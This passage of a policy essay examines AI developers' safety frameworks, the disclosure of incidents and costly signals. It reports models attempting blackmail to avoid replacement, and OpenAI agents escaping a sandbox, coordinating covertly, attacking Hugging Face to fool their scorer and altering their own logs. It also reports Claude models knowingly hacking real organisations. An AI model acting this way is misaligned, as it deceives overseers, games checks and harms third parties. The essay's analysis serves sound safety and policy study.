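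The argument about honesty applies to every company that copied the original design, because a company whose own judgement triggers a penalty has a reason to judge leniently. But Anthropic could have kept the penalty and let an outside examiner decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. This answers only half of Karnofsky's case, since the examiner would still have depended on Anthropic for access and the problem of impossible deadlines would have remained.

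Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later changed their minds. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They still see a loss, because releasing a model in breach of a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They think a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable danger and defends the release will not draw the same scrutiny. They would have liked more promises that Anthropic could keep by itself, such as a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap.

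One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers was much harsher, writing that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute wants Anthropic to restore the pause commitment. Karnofsky responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy, so little is lost by admitting it. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it would pause.

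### What rivals did with their own promises

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. Many had in fact begun earlier. The history of one kind of clause, which lets a company relax if its competitors are less careful, shows this best:

- September 2023: METR's proposal for RSPs suggests a way out for a company whose rivals rush ahead. Anthropic's first RSP has a narrow version, for an "extreme emergency".
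- October 2024: In version 2 of the RSP, Anthropic widens the clause. It may now lower its safeguards if another developer passes one of its thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent protection.
- April 2025: OpenAI adds a clause of this kind in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).
- September 2025: Google DeepMind, in version 3 of its framework, allows itself to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on release.
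- February 2026: Anthropic makes the lower level of protection its starting point. It will do more if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore gave themselves permission to relax their commitments well before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. xAI did too. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025 it changed "would" to "may" in many of its promises and dropped its commitment to outside testing of safeguards. None of these changes can be a response to version 3 of Anthropic's policy. The companies may have been following Anthropic's earlier clause or METR's advice. It seems more likely that all of them were under the same competitive pressure, which permission to relax eases without requiring them to give anything up.

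Meta's timing fits the worry better. It published a new framework on 7 April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic's. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the Future of Life Institute, said in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that Meta and Google DeepMind had both promised to pause even if others didn't, and had "voided those commitments entirely". Six weeks is a short time for a large company to rewrite such a policy, so Meta may have decided before it saw Anthropic's version 3. The institute also credits Meta with describing risks in more detail than before, so Meta seems to have made roughly the same trade as Anthropic, giving up a promise and publishing more.

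Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor lacks them are dangerous even if each company applies them honestly. Suppose three companies have strong safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and one drops its own. An attacker can now use that company's model, so the other two can truthfully say that relaxing their safeguards would add little risk. Once they have relaxed them, the first company can truthfully say that restoring its own would reduce the risk very little, because the attacker would go elsewhere. All three companies then stay at the lower level of protection, even though each decision looks harmless by itself.

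Anthropic has promised to match a rival's better mitigations, so if OpenAI found a cheaper way to stop jailbreaks, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to catch up. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will copy this promise. However, it applies only when there is strong evidence that the rival's measure is better, and Anthropic can decline if its own costs would be much higher. If every company promised only to match the others, none would have to improve its mitigations first.

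Karnofsky hopes that rivals will also copy the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. His policy doesn't force anyone to write a good report, but he expects outsiders to compare the reports and press companies whose reports are poor. If the reports do spread, it will again be hard to say why, because Williams and Freund note that companies are expected to give regulators much of the same information under California's SB 53 and the European code of practice.

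### What happened to the chemical industry's code

The AI studies grade companies' documents and disclosures, but they can't show whether adopting a framework reduced any company's risk. Showing that would require a measure of harm and a group of similar companies without a framework. Researchers have had both for Responsible Care, a code of conduct in the chemical industry.

The chemical industry introduced the code after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. From the late 1980s, the industry's main American trade association required its members to follow the code, which covered pollution, accident prevention and dealings with local communities. For many years the association did not require outside audits and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

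King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' factories with those of non-members between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic releases that American factories must report by law, weighted them by each chemical's toxicity, and adjusted for factory size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

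This left open whether the code itself made a difference or merely attracted companies that would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the two. They followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of ordinary progress.

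A code without penalties might do nothing. If it did harm, one possible reason is that membership reassured neighbours and regulators, who then applied less pressure. In the inequality, a company would earn R for joining whether or not it adopted any mitigation, and might also face a smaller P. A safety framework could have the same effect if officials took its existence as proof that a company was careful.

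AI frameworks may do better than Responsible Care for two reasons. Each company publishes its own text, so outsiders can see when it weakens a promise, as they did within hours of version 3's publication. The companies that signed up first also seem to have been the more careful ones, whereas Responsible Care attracted heavier polluters. But every large chemical factory had to report a yearly measure of harm, which AI lacks. Tests like FAR.AI's are the nearest equivalent. If testers repeated them every year and included companies without a framework, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, the results could begin to show whether frameworks affect how well a company's safeguards work.

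## Publishing evidence of danger

A company that underestimates a danger will do too little to reduce it. A rival that has already found the danger can correct the mistake by publishing its evidence.

Publishing evidence of danger helps only if a finding about one company's models also applies to another's. It often does, because frontier developers build their models in similar ways. They all use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may learn to earn it by cheating. They also share suppliers. A firm called Irregular ran security tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the same kind of mistake in its test set-up exposed all three.

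A sceptical rival can repeat a published test on its own models, usually for much less than the mitigation would cost. The rival's researchers read the same publications and can ask their managers why nobody has run the test. Their questions may influence managers more than the publication itself, since managers have more reason to suspect a competitor's motives than an employee's. But outsiders rarely see these conversations, so there is little evidence of how often they have any effect.

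### Laboratory demonstrations and tests of a rival's models

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers build a situation in which a model might misbehave and record what it does. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers by putting each in charge of an invented company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%. Anthropic published the code, so any of these companies could check the result for its own model. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options and knew of no such case in real use, so a rival could accept the results and still see no reason to delay a product.

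A demonstration is more useful to a rival when it identifies a cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 flawed tasks that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models. A rival can learn from this comparison which part of its own training to inspect.

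Companies can also test each other's models. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as making drugs or biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

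A company's own tests tend to cover the failures it has already thought of, so an outsider's tests are a good way to find others. It is unclear whether this exchange changed either company's models. OpenAI said that GPT-5 had improved on several of the weaknesses, but it released the model within weeks of the tests, so most of that work must have started earlier. Access for such tests also depends on the rival's goodwill. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

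A report of a real incident is harder to dismiss than either kind of test, because nobody designed the situation to make the model look bad. Frontier developers published several such reports in the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. They worked as agents, able to use software tools and take many steps without supervision. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the most they could do.

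Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, then used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at the company and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected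 the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, and the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. They succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. A rival that relies on such records to supervise its own agents has reason to worry.

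OpenAI admits in its technical report that it missed early signs. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI shut down the compromised service. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

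Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence). This is her personal opinion, but her surprise is informative because she works at METR, which studies what AI agents can do.

### What prompted the other disclosures

Within three months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

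| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents | A review that it began because of OpenAI's disclosure |
| 5 August | Meta confirms one incident | A news report |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms that its agents wrote to a German wiki | A report by outside researchers |
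| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth incident | A search for records to give METR |
| By 17 September | OpenAI publishes six cases under a new disclosure framework | Its promise of a framework after the wiki incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms three incidents | A news report |
| By 16 October | OpenAI has published 19 cases | The same framework |

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it started its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had found all three incidents, the earliest from April. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything, so without OpenAI's disclosure the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

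In each of Anthropic's incidents, a model was tasked with breaking into an invented company's computers. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake at Irregular had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems.

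The warning probably reached Meta and Google through Irregular. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. A spokesperson for Irregular says in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) that all the relevant labs had been notified by late July. If so, OpenAI's disclosure led to private warnings to two other competitors within about ten days.

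Neither Meta nor Google told the public straight away. Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) says Meta confirmed its incident after The Information had reported it. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates the confirmation to 5 August, about a week after Irregular's notice. Google waited about seven weeks, until The Wall Street Journal published the story. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet for months, which is fair if one counts from the incidents in May. Google says it made sure the three affected organisations knew.

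Outsiders also forced some of OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI took responsibility for the intrusion after Hugging Face had made it public. In the wiki case, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German site for software developers. They published their report on a Friday, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The article adds that the European code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki posts do not clearly count as either.

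The Australian government had to wait longest. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the agency responsible, Services Australia, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays within the government too.

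Part of the problem was that OpenAI was slow to discover what its models had done. Most of its 19 published cases took place in May or June. OpenAI did not learn of three of the four cases it added in October until August or September, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Only better monitoring would have revealed those three sooner, because a rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly after discovery would not have made OpenAI discover them any earlier.

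Overall, rivals' disclosures seem to have prompted companies to search their own records, but journalists, victims and outside researchers were better at making them publish what they found. Anthropic is the main exception. It published its first three incidents within a week of finding them, although it had an incentive to do so, because they looked mild beside OpenAI's and its post listed the differences. OpenAI's later reports are a partial exception. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were made under a new disclosure framework. OpenAI had promised the framework under pressure, but then used it to report new cases of its own.

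### What rivals changed

Anthropic made the best-documented changes. It paused outside partners' security tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, until new protections were ready. It built a monitor that blocks agents' attempts to escape from a sandbox. It also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, which slowed development.

Most of these changes might have followed from Anthropic's own incidents, but one clearly came from OpenAI's. Anthropic's models had reached the internet through an open connection, which a company can fix by closing it, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed sandbox through an unknown flaw. Anthropic writes that OpenAI's disclosure "made clear that we should focus on hardening the sandbox itself". Anthropic moved its high-risk security tests to stronger isolation and set its unreleased models to look for ways out of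 the sandbox. This is a nearly ideal example of published evidence raising a rival's estimate of Δp, because Anthropic acted on a danger it had read about but not yet experienced.

Anthropic also asked every partner that tests its unreleased models with weakened safeguards to commit to a list of practices. For example, before a test, the partner should confirm that the task has a solution and tell the model which systems it may attack. Google says it worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing processes, and Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems. Because several developers use Irregular, a fix there can protect all of them.

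Meta promised to give a full account after it investigated. According to Forlini, OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, and now monitors all its reinforcement learning and test traffic for misbehaviour.

The incidents may also have increased R, the reward from customers. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that security was "moving up" among companies' criteria for choosing technology suppliers. Politicians also reacted. On 7 August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter about Meta's incident, calling for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose.

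The evidence has had a less encouraging effect on the speed of the race. In his September essay, Amodei names the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons why he now wants to slow the improvement of AI. He argues that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it, and commits Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. But the speed limits he proposes depend on coordination with other companies, some of which would need government support. More than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, also joined a warning that the world has a "limited window" to prepare for attacks by AI (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026), but signing it required very little of them.

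So far, published evidence seems to have led companies to adopt mitigations that took them weeks at most. These mitigations also protect the companies themselves from embarrassment and legal trouble, which makes them easier to justify than protections that mostly benefit outsiders.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Publishing can also increase danger. The best-known argument for this is a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

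- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI causes no disaster if that team wins.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another.

The team with the highest value of c − s wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 1, a team considers a rival winning safely to be as bad as a disaster.

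How much safety the winner chooses depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ / (n × e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (e × (n − 1) + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case s cannot be higher than 1. The last formula follows from the second team's options. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it and win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). These payoffs are equal at s = Δ / e, and if the leader chooses more safety than that, the second team does better by overtaking it. If the two teams discover that they are almost level, Δ is close to zero and so is the winner's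 safety.

With two teams and μ equal to 1, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Extreme enmity (e = 1) | Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In this example, the risk is indeed lowest when teams know neither. But once each team knows its own capability, learning the other's makes no difference at extreme enmity and lowers the risk at moderate enmity, because the leader sometimes discovers that it is far enough ahead to be careful.

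Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study this more generally by allowing for luck. In their model, a small lead makes victory more likely but does not guarantee it. They call a race more decisive when a small lead increases the chance of winning by more, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information about rivals gives teams less reason to cut corners when it shows they are far apart, and more reason when it shows they are close.

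Frontier developers can no longer be completely ignorant of each other's capabilities, because each can test the models that the others release. They can still keep quiet about unreleased models and the pace of their research. These theoretical models suggest that such secrecy is most worthwhile when two competitors are nearly level. But secrecy can also hide a large lead, and a rival that wrongly believes it is level may cut corners on safety unnecessarily.

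### Danger and capability in the same report

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are and can learn only about who is ahead. Real developers can also be wrong about the danger, so the model gives no reason to avoid publishing evidence of danger that doesn't reveal who is ahead.

It is hard to publish evidence that an AI is dangerous without also revealing how capable it is. OpenAI's rivals learned from the reports on the Hugging Face attack that a company could lose control of its agents for days without noticing. They also learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model whose agents could find unknown security flaws and organise hundreds of other agents. The delayed release of Claude Mythos likewise signalled both danger and capability to Anthropic's rivals.

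The invented company shows how the two can cancel out. Suppose a report convinces it that the mitigation cuts the risk by one percentage point instead of a tenth of one. It now values the mitigation at $50 million instead of $5 million. But the report also shows that the technology is more powerful than the company thought, so it raises its estimate of the cost of a month's delay from $100 million to $150 million. The company was $145 million short of adopting the mitigation before the report and is $150 million short after it, even though it understands the danger better.

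*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests sending the two kinds of news to different audiences. Developers would share information about risks, incidents and mitigations with other developers, outside experts and the government. They would share details of how they build their models, including current and planned training, only with the government. A developer would receive others' reports only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to join. The scheme also covers near misses, which companies could otherwise keep to themselves because nobody was harmed.

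Kolt and his colleagues concede that the categories overlap. A technique that makes a model follow its developers' intentions more reliably is a mitigation, but it also makes the model a better product. The list of things to share with rivals includes dangerous capabilities, which are often the ones a competitor wants to match. The scheme would probably work best for failures in testing and monitoring, which rivals can learn from without learning how to build a stronger model.

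Some of the redactions in the summer's reports kept information about OpenAI's models from competitors, though they also left readers with less evidence. OpenAI removed certain quantities and limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote, for commercial reasons. Other details could help attackers. OpenAI reported one vulnerability to the software's maker on 6 July, weeks before it published anything, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had entered.

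A harsh reception for one report can also make the next company keep quiet. METR says it worried about this when it wrote about OpenAI, because a company might not invite investigators again. It acknowledges that this concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Lawyers can also quote a disclosure in court. If only the companies that disclose incidents suffer for them, R is negative for honesty, and rivals are safest if they don't look for incidents.

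### What would persuade a competitor

Anthropic's first account of its incidents shows why a report should state its limits. On 30 July the company wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this interpretation in September, after more experiments. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

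A rival that trusted the July account might have fixed its network settings and left its training unchanged. But Anthropic had warned that its understanding was preliminary and that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, which gave readers a reason to wait before drawing the reassuring conclusion.

Outside investigators make a report more credible, because a competitor has less reason to suspect them of advertising or of playing down a fault. How much more credible depends on the terms they work under. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the dates they could study, and their scope excluded OpenAI's response to the attack. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. They then had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis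 to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Anthropic has since offered METR better terms. The investigation is planned to last eight weeks at first, METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. Anthropic could be improving on a practice that OpenAI started, which would be an example of the race to the top. But Anthropic was already talking to METR on 30 July, the day after METR's first visit to OpenAI began, so it may not have been copying OpenAI.

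A competitor also needs to know how often the problem occurs and what to compare that rate with. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about four in every 100,000. A bare count, such as OpenAI's 19 cases, is much harder to interpret and can even mislead, because a company that searches harder will find more. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth incident, which dated from January. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. If customers or journalists ranked companies by the number of incidents they admit, they would reward those that search least.

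Evidence is most persuasive to a rival when the rival can reproduce the result with its own model. The reports differ in how much they allow this. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave its agents, which makes it harder to tell how much those instructions contributed to the attack. But OpenAI shared enough detail for Anthropic to simulate parts of the incident and test its own models.

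Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript. It also rebuilt the scenario as a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the test. A rival that builds a similar test from the transcript will have the same difficulty interpreting its results, but it will have a figure for its own model that it can't blame on Anthropic's training or on a mistake at Irregular.

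## Costly choices and whether they make a warning credible

A rival that can repeat a published test on its own model doesn't have to trust the company that published it. Often the rival can't do this, because the evidence comes from an unreleased model or the danger is a year or two away. It then has to judge whether the company means its warning. Every frontier developer says it cares about safety, so a rival learns very little from the statement alone. A company can make its warning more believable by sending a costly signal, which means giving up something it would have kept if it didn't believe the warning.

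### How a costly signal works

The economist Michael Spence set out the basic model in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can't see how able an applicant is, and less able people find education harder. If the higher wage makes a degree worthwhile only for able people, only they will get one, and employers can rely on it as a sign of ability even if the applicants learned nothing useful.

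For an AI developer the condition is

cost to a sincere company < B < cost to an insincere company

where B is what a company gains when others believe it. A delayed release costs both companies the same sales. But the sincere company also prevents harm that it cares about, so its net cost is lower.

Suppose each month of delay costs a company $100 million in sales. A month's work on safeguards prevents harm that the sincere company would pay $60 million to avoid, so its net cost is $40 million a month. The insincere company expects no harm, so it bears the full $100 million. Being believed is worth $150 million to either company.

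| Length of delay | Net cost to the sincere company | Net cost to the insincere company | Who delays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $40 million | $100 million | Both |
| 3 months | $120 million | $300 million | Only the sincere company |
| 6 months | $240 million | $600 million | Neither |

In this example, a delay distinguishes the sincere company from the insincere one only if it lasts between about six weeks and just under four months. The insincere company would be willing to fake a shorter delay. A company that delayed for six months would have to be even more worried than the sincere company.

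Now suppose that, during a three-month delay, the company sells early access to a few large customers for $200 million. The sincere company comes out $80 million ahead even if no one believes its warning. The insincere company's net cost drops to $100 million, which is less than the $150 million it gains from being believed, so it delays too, and the delay now proves little about whether a company is sincere.

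Real choices rarely separate sincere companies from insincere ones completely. Suppose a rival initially thinks a company's warning is as likely to be sincere as not, then sees the company delay a release. If every sincere company would delay but only one in five insincere companies would, the rival should become 83% confident that the warning is sincere. If nine in ten insincere companies would delay because early access is so profitable, the rival should be only 53% confident.

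A rival can also accept that a company is sincere and still think the company is wrong. Even a rival that is convinced may not act. The invented company from the first section was still $100 million short of adopting the mitigation after it was fully convinced that the mitigation cuts the risk by one percentage point.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied signalling to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They distinguish four kinds of cost:

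- Tied hands: a company pays only if it breaks a public commitment.
- Sunk costs: it pays at the start and can't get the money back.
- Instalment costs: it keeps paying over a long period.
- Reducible costs: it pays at the start but can recover the money later, depending on what it does.

"Decoding Intentions" gives as an example of an instalment cost Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar. The paper describes this as a signal of restraint. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, was then a director of OpenAI, which released ChatGPT first. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the rush that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

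Anthropic's original promise to pause was an attempt to bind itself. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. But Anthropic could still rewrite the policy, and did so in February 2026. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in its commitments as a result, a real loss that Anthropic was evidently willing to accept.

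### Amodei's list and Calvin's

In October 2026, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei posted on X a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially while making AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who two days earlier had criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of an AI bill it had drafted.

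Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, compares Amodei's list with Calvin's. Amodei's consists of support for SB 53 and export controls, strict biology safeguards, the delay of Mythos, a policy essay, the clash with the Pentagon, the refusal to sell to companies based in China, long safety reports, and a recent gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's nine items include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the loss of the pause commitment, and the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law.

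Amodei calls the spending ordinary business and defends the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He accepts that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's items better, including the draft bill and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, for Claude's attacks on real organisations.

The items on the two lists shouldn't count equally, because some are much better evidence about sincerity than others. An insincere company would buy $500 billion of computing power, but so would a sincere one that believed it had to be at the frontier to influence the industry. The letter to Congress is better evidence, because staying at the frontier did not require Anthropic to give lawmakers a reassuring explanation so early, and Anthropic later walked it back.

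Some of Amodei's items are weak evidence too. An essay costs little, and a gift of stock, however generous, says nothing about a particular danger. Four of his decisions had a clearer price:

| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Another possible motive | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Mythos-class models from general release | Part of its lead | Avoiding blame for cyberattacks, and publicity | A Chinese developer nearly caught up |
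| Strict biology safeguards | Customers with harmless requests | Avoiding lawsuits | Some used the strictness to win customers |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A contract and a place on a blacklist | Goodwill among staff and consumers | OpenAI took the work |
| Barring companies controlled from China | Their business | Protecting its technology, and support in Washington | OpenAI stopped supporting the related export controls |

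Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to selected partners that defend against such attacks. Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

Anthropic's delay of the general release is probably the best signal on the list, because the company gave up something large and the sacrifice matched the danger it was warning about. But it gave up less than it seems to have, since the delay postpones sales and the company can keep using the model for its own research. A company that cared only about its reputation might also have hesitated to sell a powerful hacking tool to everyone.

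Amodei does not name a rival that held back a model because Anthropic had done so. According to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws by October. The delay gave defenders four months to prepare, which may have justified it, but it did not keep the capability rare for long.

Anthropic's biology safeguards are an instalment cost, meaning one the company keeps paying over time. Amodei says they are strict enough that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use them in sales pitches against Anthropic. A company that keeps losing customers over its safeguards has to decide repeatedly that they are worth it, which is harder to fake than one dramatic gesture. But the rivals' pitches are the opposite of a race to the top, because they treat strict safeguards as a weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood FAR.AI's attacks, so at least one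 rival has invested in strong safeguards, though perhaps for its own reasons.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then ended the company's contract and designated it a supply-chain risk.

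The courts have disagreed about this. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and its ruling still stood in mid-November.

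An insincere company would probably have found wording that let it keep the contract. Consumers rewarded Anthropic afterwards, but it could hardly have counted on that. So the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money for a principle. That principle concerned what a government may do with an AI model, though, so the refusal gives a rival no evidence about whether the next model might escape its developer's control.

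The appeals court's decision may discourage rivals from adopting this kind of safeguard. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer that wants government business could conclude that keeping some control over how customers use its model is commercially risky. P in the inequality would then be negative for this kind of safeguard, because the law would penalise the company that adopts it.

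Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies controlled from China is the weakest of the four as a signal of concern about safety. Anthropic loses sales, but the refusal also makes it harder for Chinese developers to train their models on Claude's answers, which helps Anthropic stay ahead. Those developers are the rivals most affected, and they are more likely to see the refusal as an attack on their business than as a reason to be careful. Mowshowitz thinks legitimate outside pressures forced several of the nine decisions, sometimes in ways the public can't see, and he doesn't believe any of the nine was a "nefarious scheme".

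### Delaying the next model

Delaying a training run affects the race more directly than delaying a release, because it can slow development of the next model as well as sales of the current one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have now delayed training runs.

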